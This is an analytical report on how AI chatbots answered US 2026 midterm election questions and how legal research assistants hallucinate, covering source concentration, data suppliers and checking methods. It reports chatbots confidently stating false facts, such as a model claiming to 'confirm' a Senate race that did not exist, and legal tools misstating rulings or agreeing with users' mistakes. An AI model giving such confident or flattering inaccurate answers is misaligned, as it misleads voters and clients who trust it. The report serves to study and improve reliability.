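Regularly rechecking a company's own documents takes a lot of work. Rechecking election information is harder because candidates withdraw, courts redraw districts and polling places move. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which filled seats in Congress and many state and local offices, former technology executive Ben Torres Ezrick used AI agents to do this work for his one-person website, the Ballot Brief. The site became one of chatbots' main sources on the elections.

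The Washington Post reported this in one of two investigations published in late October. It is unclear how many voters relied on such answers. The Post cited a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Pew survey that put the figure at 8 per cent of voters. The surveys may have covered different periods. Use rose as the election approached. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, reported that 0.51 per cent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share above 5 per cent on Election Day.

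### A website built for chatbots

Ezrick's agents searched the web and compiled profiles of thousands of candidates, which he hoped both people and chatbots would read. In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) reported for the Post that ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. By Ezrick's own count, Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

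For these tests, the Post and the data firm Promptwatch used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity. They took an address in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties and asked for a voter guide listing every race there and the candidates' views on the biggest issues.

The Post found many mistakes on the Ballot Brief. One profile credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error in an answer. Another profile merged two men named Robert Garcia who were both running in California. Profiles listed the wrong committee posts for several House members, and some stated incorrectly that a member of Congress seemed to have no campaign website. Ezrick made several changes after the Post showed him its findings. He said he strives for accuracy and doesn't want the site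 to be a voter's only source.

Two other new AI-built sites, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote, also appeared regularly in the answers. The founder of Smarter.Vote thinks chatbots use his site because it cites its sources, though he didn't plan this as a way to attract them. Gina Chua, a journalist who studies AI and news, similarly concludes in *Where Truth Lies* (2026) that the models selected sources for their structure rather than their reliability. Retrieval matches pages by subject without testing whether they are true, so a tidy page about a single candidate has an advantage even when it is wrong.

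The sites also had less competition than they should have had, because faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, a long-established election encyclopedia with a team of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered the block, and Ballotpedia lifted it in October. The block may partly explain ChatGPT's reliance on the newcomers.

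When the Post showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell from 22 per cent of answers to 4 per cent in a second round of tests. Copilot's also fell after the story ran, according to Chua. Claude had first used voter guides from established nonprofits, but in the second round it often linked to the Ballot Brief, and Anthropic did not explain the change. OpenAI deserves credit for responding quickly, but it did so only after a newspaper had run thousands of tests, and the drop in citations doesn't show that better websites replaced the Ballot Brief.

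Such a site could do the most harm in small races. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help choosing how to vote in judicial contests and on ballot measures than in prominent races. A candidate for county judge may have only three pages written about them, compared with hundreds for a US Senate candidate, and one of those three may come from the Ballot Brief.

### Voter guides for every county

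In the other investigation, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) checked more than 3,000 of the guides for errors. Every US voter has a House race on the midterm ballot, so every guide should have named the voter's congressional district. The chatbots named no district in 48 per cent of the guides and the wrong one in 22 per cent of the rest, so about 41 per cent of all the guides gave the right district.

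Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. A missing district is less harmful than a wrong one because the voter knows to look elsewhere.

Other mistakes concerned the candidates. ChatGPT wrongly reported that Missouri had a Senate race in 2026. Claude wrote that it could "confirm" a Senate contest in Wyoming between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. AI Mode assigned an address in Maryland's 4th district to the 5th, then told the voter that Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger there, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

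The Post traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, which put the county in the wrong congressional district. The man who runs the site called it "a small beta site" and was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. He has since corrected the page.

Alexa+ was among the worst performers in the tests, although Amazon said that Alexa is designed to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press, RealClearPolitics and Ballotpedia, and not on AI-generated databases. If it worked that way during the tests, a short list of reputable sites did not prevent the poor performance, and bad websites can't explain all the errors. Amazon said it had found the cause, which the Post did not report, and paused Alexa's ability to write voter guides.

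The task itself is probably part of the difficulty. A district's boundary can run down the middle of a street, so software has to look up an address in a database of boundaries to find its district. A language model that searches for the name of the county will find pages about every district that touches it and may pick the wrong district, even if each page is correct.

Most of the guides included a warning or a link to a state's own lookup tool, but often below hundreds of words of confidently worded text, where few readers were likely to act on it.

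### Where the trusted data came from

OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for better information, mainly through Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting information from election offices and supplies it to technology companies. The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, which publish their rules in different ways, so collecting the information takes a lot of clerical work. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes state and local officials as "the source of truth" for the nonprofit's data. Its staff do the research, using their existing contacts in those offices, and update the records as things change.

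The data covers registration, identification rules, voting locations and ballot information for federal, state and local elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works (2026). If a polling place has to move on Election Day, the nonprofit can also send out the new address quickly. Neither description gives an error rate, so an outsider has to judge the data by the process that produces it.

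A chatbot company can answer a voter's question directly from the data, send the voter to a trusted page such as the nonprofit's TurboVote site, or answer the part about dates and deadlines and link to TurboVote for the next steps.

OpenAI also licensed live vote counts from the Associated Press through the 2028 US elections, according to *OpenAI Partners With AP, Targets Cyber Threats in Major Election Integrity Push*. Vote counts are useful only after the polls close, so they could not have improved a voter guide.

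### Why the partnerships did not prevent the errors

One reason is timing. The Post's tests began in September, before OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that the Democracy Works data was live in ChatGPT. Anthropic had been working with the nonprofit since February 2024, according to Democracy Works (2024), but for most of that time it only directed users to the nonprofit's voting resources. In mid-October it was still planning to put the data itself into Claude "later this month", according to WTAG's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026). By then, many states had closed voter registration or were about to.

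The links that came before the data were a weak safeguard. Democracy Works itself writes that people rarely click on a source after reading an AI summary. A voter who has just read a guide that looks complete has little reason to visit TurboVote.

The partnerships also covered only part of what voters ask. OpenAI says its version deals with registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements. Questions about a candidate's record still went to the open web, which included the Ballot Brief. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test of whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Two models did so 92 and 95 per cent of the time on more than 600 prompts, and Anthropic concluded that it was routing users to up-to-date information. But a search that returned an AI-written profile of the wrong Robert Garcia would have counted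 as a success. Anthropic would have learned more by also checking the websites and the answers.

Chatbots also made mistakes about voting procedures, the subject of the partnerships. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a study of seven AI products commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In data collected in October, 13.9 per cent of answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date about a third of the time, Copilot's about a quarter and ChatGPT's about a tenth. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and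 Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

The study's October results span the arrival of the new data on 20 October, so they can't show whether the data helped. Testing that would require asking the same questions before and after that date and reporting the two sets of results separately.

### How concentrated the citations are

Published figures on concentration are easy to misread because they use different denominators. The Post's 22 and 75 per cent are shares of answers that cite the Ballot Brief at least once, while other studies count links. The IFPG study covered 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). At that rate, a website that appeared once in 75 per cent of answers, as the Ballot Brief did for Copilot, would account for only about 7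 per cent of the links.

The best figure for how much AI systems rely on Wikipedia for election information is a count of links. *AI and Elections*, by the American nonprofit States United, found that Wikipedia supplied 12.3 per cent of 3,481 links in answers from ChatGPT and Google AI, which States United calls an overreliance. The testers had asked basic questions in six swing states, according to CyberScoop. State election websites have the official answers, but ChatGPT mentioned one in 39.4 per cent of its responses and Google AI in 55.6 per cent.

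Wikipedia also leads outside elections. In a 2025 analysis by Profound, a marketing company that tracks chatbot citations, it was the source ChatGPT cited most, with 7.8 per cent of all links. That is a large share for one website, but more than nine in ten links went to other sites. Wikipedia received 47.9 per cent of the links to ChatGPT's ten most cited sites, a figure people sometimes misquote as its share of all citations.

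Counting links can also make the supply look more varied than it is. Democracy Works has supplied data to Google since 2018, according to its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Richardson, in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, names Democracy Works as a source for Google's AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini app. VoteMate, an AI voting assistant described in Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, also uses its data. A voter who looked up a polling place in ChatGPT, then checked it in Claude, Gemini and VoteMate, might get the same Democracy Works record four times.

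A citation also doesn't show how much an answer relied on the cited page. A chatbot may take a whole paragraph from one source and add nine links for related reading.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia is a single supplier, but its many authors argue about its articles in public. They can still make mistakes, and their sources can prove unreliable, as archive.today did in February 2026.

Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free if they follow its licence, but AI companies pay for a faster and more dependable feed through Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial arm of the foundation that runs the encyclopedia. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers too. Their payments help maintain the site they depend on. With a live feed, a correction can also reach a chatbot within minutes rather than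 at the next index refresh. Errors and vandalism can spread just as fast, so a company might do better to wait until an edit has survived for a few hours before using it.

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes and revises the articles. Users can propose changes but can't make them directly, so xAI controls the final text. Many of the first articles were close copies of Wikipedia's and carried a notice crediting it. Other chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT had cited it nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions.

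A chatbot that finds the same statement in Wikipedia and Grokipedia may have only one source for it, because xAI copied some Grokipedia text from Wikipedia in 2025. If a Wikipedia editor later corrects a copied error, the error stays in Grokipedia until Grok or a user notices it. In the meantime, the two sites disagree, and a model may present a settled matter as disputed.

### Why copies are not confirmation

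Suppose a chatbot consults three sources on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a state allows voters to register on Election Day, and goes with the majority. Each source is wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two sources are wrong or all three are:

P(wrong majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.05, this is 0.007125 + 0.000125, or about 0.7 per cent. If all three sources copied their answer from the same page, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The chatbot can then show the user three links, but they provide no more assurance than one.

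Partial copying can do as much damage. The table uses the same 5 per cent error rate throughout.

| Sources consulted | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| One | 5% |
| Three, all independent | 0.7% |
| Three, of which two share an origin | 5% |
| Five, all independent | 0.1% |
| Five, of which two share an origin | 0.7% |
| Five, of which three share an origin | 5% |

In the third row, the two copies always outvote the independent source, so consulting it achieves nothing. The last row has the same problem on a larger scale. AI-built sites are cheap to make, so someone who wanted to win such votes could make three.

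Disagreement between sources also warns of possible errors. In this example, three independent sources would disagree on about 14 per cent of questions, and a developer could send those questions to a person or have the chatbot say it isn't sure. All three would give the same wrong answer only once in 8,000 questions. Three copies of one source would never disagree, so the developer would get no warning when that source was wrong.

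Sources can make the same mistake without copying each other. If two people build candidate databases with similar AI models, both databases may merge the two Robert Garcias. Such a shared weakness has the same effect in the arithmetic as copying. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, found that 16 per cent of the sources chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-made. This overlap may therefore be common.

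Most election questions have more than two possible answers, which makes copying easier to detect. In a state with 11 congressional districts, two websites that make independent errors will often choose different wrong districts. If both choose the same wrong district, and both wrongly credit Husted with the same bill, one probably copied the other or both used the same page. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct facts, because any two competent sources will agree on the facts.

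Copies can also be less accurate than the original. Wilkins's article about the Post's voter guides, on the technology site Futurism, has the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate" beneath its headline, but that figure was the share of guides that named no district. Wilkins explains this correctly further down, but retrieval software that picked out the opening passage would pass on the mistake, with a link to an article that cites the Washington Post.

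### One supplier or several

The copying example, which seems to favour many suppliers, assumes that they are all equally good. A single supplier that is wrong less than 0.7 per cent of the time does better than three independent ones that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. Democracy Works, whose staff telephone election offices, could plausibly reach that level for polling places and deadlines, while three websites each run by one person probably could not.

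A single supplier is also easier to hold responsible. A county clerk who finds a wrong address can call one organisation, and its correction reaches every chatbot that uses the data. With 50 suppliers, the clerk would have to find and persuade each one on election day. The Ballot Brief's errors were similarly quick to correct because Ezrick was reachable and controlled the whole site.

When chatbots share a supplier, any mistake the supplier misses reaches all their users at once, and people who compare chatbots will not notice it. A supplier can also become unavailable. Democracy Works depends partly on donations, and ChatGPT lost access to Ballotpedia because of a wrong setting. If the same thing happened to Democracy Works on the morning of an election, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all lose access to its information.

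Whether one supplier or several is better depends on the kind of question. A registration deadline has an official answer, which every correct source ultimately copies from the state, so extra suppliers add little except more chances for error. For such questions, one well-staffed supplier is preferable, provided that someone else regularly checks a sample of its records against the election offices' own pages. Checking them against another customer's data would not reveal the supplier's errors, because both customers get their data from the same place.

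No office issues an official summary of a candidate's record, and any summary leaves things out. A chatbot is more likely to notice an omission or a slant if it can compare several publications that have their own reporters and, preferably, different politics. Senate races get such coverage, but races for county judge often don't. If a chatbot finds only one AI-written profile of a candidate, it would do better to say so than to repeat the profile's claims confidently.

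### Who writes the list

Preferring good suppliers requires someone to choose them. Chua considers the obvious remedy, a list of approved websites, and asks who would decide whether the Guardian belongs on it ahead of Fox News, or which source is most authoritative in Kathmandu. Such a list also favours old, well-known organisations, and keeping it current takes many staff when AI can produce thousands of new websites.

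The choice of Democracy Works was contested. The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, objected in *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information* that the nonprofit had received money from the foundation of George Soros, a billionaire who supports liberal causes, and from Pierre Omidyar, another liberal donor. Critics on the other side had a similar complaint about the Ballot Brief. Werdmuller (2026) put Ezrick's politics in the headline of *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, and the Post noted that Ezrick's former employer Rumble powers President Trump's social network.

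Neither man's money nor Ezrick's career is evidence that a polling address is wrong. The mistakes the Post described on the Ballot Brief were mostly ordinary errors made in haste, such as confusing two people with the same name. Funding matters more where the supplier has to use judgement, for example when summarising a candidate's views on abortion. It also affects whether people accept an answer. A voter who distrusts Soros may ignore a correct deadline, so a link to the state's own page is useful even when the supplier's data is accurate.

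Chua's alternative is to write down the steps that a good fact-checker follows and have an AI system apply them to each website. The system would look at the site's age, the size and qualifications of its staff, its corrections policy, who links to it and what others have written about it. The main advantage is an audit trail that shows outsiders why the system accepted or rejected a source.

The Ballot Brief would probably have scored badly on age and staff, as it should have. But so would an honest local newsletter in its first year, and a dishonest site can invent a staff page as easily as the bixonimania team invented a university. The hardest checks to fake use records held by someone else, such as a business register or a newspaper's past reporting on the site. A spot check of the content would be better still. Someone could compare 50 of a site's candidate profiles with official records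 in an afternoon, and this would probably have found some of the Ballot Brief's errors, which were common.

Separate lists for separate subjects would be easier to defend than a single list, whoever makes them. An election office is the right authority on its deadlines but has no special standing on a candidate's record. A company could publish each list with its reasons and a way to appeal, so that Ezrick could find out what his site lacked and Democracy Works' critics could point to actual errors. Publication would also help propagandists work out how to qualify, which is a reason to keep some of the spot checks unannounced.

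## Legal research assistants: vetted libraries and wrong answers

A mistake in a voter guide could come from a bad website or from a chatbot that misread a good one. Legal research assistants make misreading easier to study, because they search libraries that professionals have edited for decades. The two main American suppliers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), collect court decisions, statutes and commentary, and mark cases that later courts have overturned. When an assistant using such a library gives a wrong answer, the error usually arose in retrieval or faithfulness, the last two links in the chain from source to answer.

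Both companies presented their libraries as a remedy for hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023, and in early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

### The Stanford study

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims on products from the spring of 2024. The companies have since replaced or reworked those products, so the error rates are out of date. The study is still useful for its detailed account of how the errors arose. Most of that account comes from the 2024 preprint.

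The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that nobody could accuse it of picking the ones the tools failed. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam preparation material. Another 70 covered law that had changed or differs between courts, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on someone's solar panels.

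People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A grader who had not seen the first grades regraded 48 answers and gave the same grade to 85 per cent of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
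|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without a library. But Ask Practical Law AI looks safer in the table than it was, because it often failed to give a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI and about 45 per cent for each of the other two.

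The length of Westlaw's answers explains part of its result. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer.

### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's main assistant because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) printed Thomson Reuters' objection that Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, was the wrong product for researching cases and statutes. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim the researchers disputed was about the Westlaw assistant, which they had not tested. Both points were fair, but once Thomson Reuters gave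 the team access, the Westlaw assistant hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90 per cent. It had used hundreds of real-world research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. The company suspected that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues had chosen hard questions on purpose and don't offer their rates as an estimate for everyday use. The 42 and 90 per cent figures could therefore both be right for different questions. Outsiders can examine the Stanford questions but have to trust the company's description of its own.

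LexisNexis responded that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that it had released an improved version in late April, just as the testing ended. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company wrote that it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations, which means only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

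### Where the errors arose

The three tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answers.

Sometimes the search found the wrong passage. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Software that measures similarity rates the two phrases as close. Ask Practical Law AI evidently didn't work out what a problem was about before searching, as a lawyer would, when it received a bar exam question about a plane crash and an airline's motion to dismiss the lawsuit. The question was about negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

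At other times, the model had the right passage but misread it. Westlaw's assistant wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. The passage described an announcement by Linden, the company being sued. In other answers, the assistant stated the opposite of what courts, including the US Supreme Court, had decided.

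Overruled cases caused a problem that better reading of a single passage can't solve. Under *Arturo D.*, California courts once allowed police to search a car for identification if the driver couldn't produce any. Lexis+ AI described that rule as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled *Arturo D.* Overruled cases, like retracted papers, stay in the collection after they lose their authority. A legal library has to keep these cases because lawyers need them to follow how the law developed.

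Westlaw's assistant may have had a safeguard against this that backfired. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and the researchers never saw the assistant cite a flagged case, but they did see it state rules from overruled cases without a citation. They suspect that the software wrote the text first, then added citations and suppressed the flagged ones. If so, the sentences most likely to be wrong were missing the citations that would have best helped users notice the error.

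Finally, a tool can cite a real case that does not support its claim. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a case from Virginia. The case exists, but Wilgarten is fictional and Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The search had probably matched the name to the plaintiff, William Luther.

The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. Some tools' columns add up to more than 100 per cent because an answer could have several causes.

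| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply (overruled, wrong court or wrong statute) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are informed guesses, since the researchers could see which documents the model received but not which parts of them, and Lexis+ AI's column covers only about 30 answers. Still, Westlaw would probably have gained most from a better language model, and Lexis+ AI from a better search.

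### Accuracy in late 2025 and 2026

Newer tests give very different impressions, depending on the task and on which companies took part.

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared three legal products and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 US research questions. All four products scored higher than the lawyers, and their average scores were within four points of each other, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The legal products' clearest advantage over ChatGPT was in backing answers with valid sources, where they scored six points higher, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*.

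The products were Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, all from smaller companies. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. If companies can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

The market leaders did much worse in a harder test. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance laws in the 50 states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58 per cent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 per cent, while answering yes every time would have scored 50 per cent. Westlaw's tool found 91 per cent of the laws that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI was usually right when it answered yes, but it found only 29 per cent of the laws.

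The design of each product seems to have contributed to the wrong answers. Westlaw limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation from theirs. With Lexis+ AI, they asked 24 of the questions again, naming three states at a time instead of asking for a survey of all 50. Twelve answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 per cent, although the library was presumably the same.

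Some of the researchers had also built a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83 per cent. The official answer key had gaps, and the researchers fully corrected for them only when scoring STARA. A spot check suggests that the same correction would have raised the commercial tools' scores somewhat, Lexis+ AI's more than Westlaw's. Few lawyers need 50-state surveys every day, so these figures shouldn't be read as error rates for ordinary questions.

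Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested research systems instead of products. They combined two search methods with four language models and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8 to 48 per cent. The newest model, GPT-5, had the best result but also some mediocre ones. Neither search method was better for every model. On the data protection law, 20 per cent of GPT-5's answers had an unsupported claim with keyword search and 36 per cent with embedding search, while GPT-4 did better with embedding search.

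The same study shows why a low error rate per claim can still spoil many answers. With keyword search on the data protection law, only 1.5 per cent of GPT-5's claims lacked support, but an average answer contained 18 claims. If errors struck independently, about 24 per cent of such answers would contain at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ ≈ 0.24

The measured figure was a little lower because some answers contained several errors. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count that includes only claims the source contradicts. These claims should be a subset of all unsupported claims, but for several systems the stricter count is the higher of the two, so it is hard to rely on.

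The underlying models have since improved. The best model scored 88.6 per cent as of 1 October 2026 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks that mostly supply the text to be analysed (Vals AI, *LegalBench*). The score is a fair indication of how well models read legal text, but it does not measure how well they search for it.

Court records show that the errors still reach real cases. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer's staff member used CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' newer assistant, to draft briefs in a criminal appeal before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The opening brief contained three quotations that did not appear in their sources, and the briefs misrepresented two of the court's rulings, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The court removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment.

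*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. These counts don't give an error rate for any product, because most of the matters may involve general chatbots and the counts grow partly because more people use AI. They do show that checking only whether a cited case exists would miss a large part of the problem.

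Nobody appears to have published an independent test of CoCounsel or Protégé, its LexisNexis counterpart, on ordinary legal questions. The evidence suggests that good tools now answer routine US legal questions about as accurately as lawyers do, but that the products most lawyers use can still be wrong a third of the time or more when a task requires a complete search.

### The same gap in medicine, news and statistics

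Medical answers have shown the same weakness. In the SourceCheckup study, published in 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues had language models answer medical questions with links to credible sources for every fact. They then used a model to split each answer into separate medical statements that could be compared with the linked pages, as shown by the prompts in the 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* Between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. An unsupported statement can still be true, so these figures don't measure how often the medical information was wrong.

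For news, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At least one significant issue appeared in 45 per cent of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies affected 20 per cent. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

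The broadcasters were judging chatbots that compete with them for audiences, but others can easily check the attributions. The EBU found some improvement on an earlier BBC study. It does not seem to have repeated its study in 2026, so the figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

A small example from Uruguay shows the problem most clearly because the source was a single official dataset. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open data, helped the government connect an AI assistant to its national energy statistics. The foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) recounts that the assistant, when asked about changes in the figures, partly attributed them to "climate factors", although the dataset contained no climate data. Weather affects energy use, so the explanation may have been right, but a reader would have assumed that it came from the government.

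The foundation found that connecting the assistant to the data was fairly easy, but explaining the data to it took longer than the programming. Somebody had to write down, for example, whether "import" included energy that only passed through the country. The World Economic Forum's *How organizations can publish knowledge that AI can use responsibly* (2026) proposes that publishers also release test questions, with notes on what their data can't establish. A statistics office could include a question about why a figure changed, to which the correct answer is that the data doesn't show the reason. This would take little work and is worth trying, though developers might end up training their systems to pass the published questions.

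### Checking each sentence against its source

A developer can add a checking step before the user sees an answer. Software splits the answer into separate claims, and a model decides whether the cited passage supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The developer can then remove the unsupported claims or mark them for the user.

| Error in the answer | Result of comparing it with the cited passage |
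|---|---|
| An explanation the source doesn't contain, such as the climate factors | Caught, because nothing in the source supports it |
| A company's statement credited to the court | Caught, if the checking model reads more carefully than the first one |
| A faithful summary of a passage about the wrong doctrine | Missed |
| A rule from an overruled case, cited to that case | Missed, because the case does state the rule |
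| An important exception left out | Missed, because every remaining sentence has support |
| A mistake in the source itself | Missed |

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal check should therefore also cover whether a source has authority over the question, given the court, the date and the source's current status. Lawyers can already check for overruled cases with citators, services that track how later courts have treated a decision. The best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. In September 2026 the software company Filevine launched an AI citator with a companion tool for checking briefs. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*, reported that Filevine's chief executive claims they perform at least as well as the leading citators.

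A citator can also approve a citation in an answer that gets the law wrong. In a trial run before the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI was wrong about the legal test for abortion restrictions. It relied on the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. But it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* instead of *Casey* itself. *Reynolds* described *Casey*, and no court had overturned it, so Shepard's gave the citation a positive symbol.

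Even the basic check of whether a source supports a statement is far from perfect. In the SourceCheckup preprint, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on this about 88 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would disagree on two or three statements in an answer with 20.

Demir used CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from US court opinions, to test whether models can tell when the right legal authority is missing. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the court's short summary of that case's decision is hidden, and the model has to choose it from five options. Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 passages. In 1,670 of them, he also replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case. Six ordinary language models still chose a wrong summary in 38 to 86 per cent of those 1,670 passages.

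He also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong summary in 30 per cent of the altered passages. But it also rejected the right summary in 26 per cent of the intact ones, while every ordinary model did so in less than 8 per cent.

The better choice depends on how common bad citations are. Suppose ten of a brief's 100 citations are unsupported and the error rates from Demir's test hold. Jev would miss three of the ten and wrongly flag about 24 of the good ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the ordinary models, would miss about four and wrongly flag at most seven. Jev would be better only if missing a bad citation were more than about 20 times as harmful as having to reread a good one. That may well be true for a lawyer who could lose a client's appeal, but a lawyer who keeps getting false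 alarms may stop reading them.

Combining the two kinds of model works better than using either alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by half, but a person had to review more passages. The test used only small, cheap models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Choosing from a list is also simpler than checking a paragraph in which a lawyer has combined three cases.

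### Whether a trusted source makes users check less

Thomson Reuters argued in its reply that users can typically identify inaccurate answers quickly by following the references and using tools such as KeyCite. That is true of users who do so, but a respectable source beside an answer may make people less likely to check.

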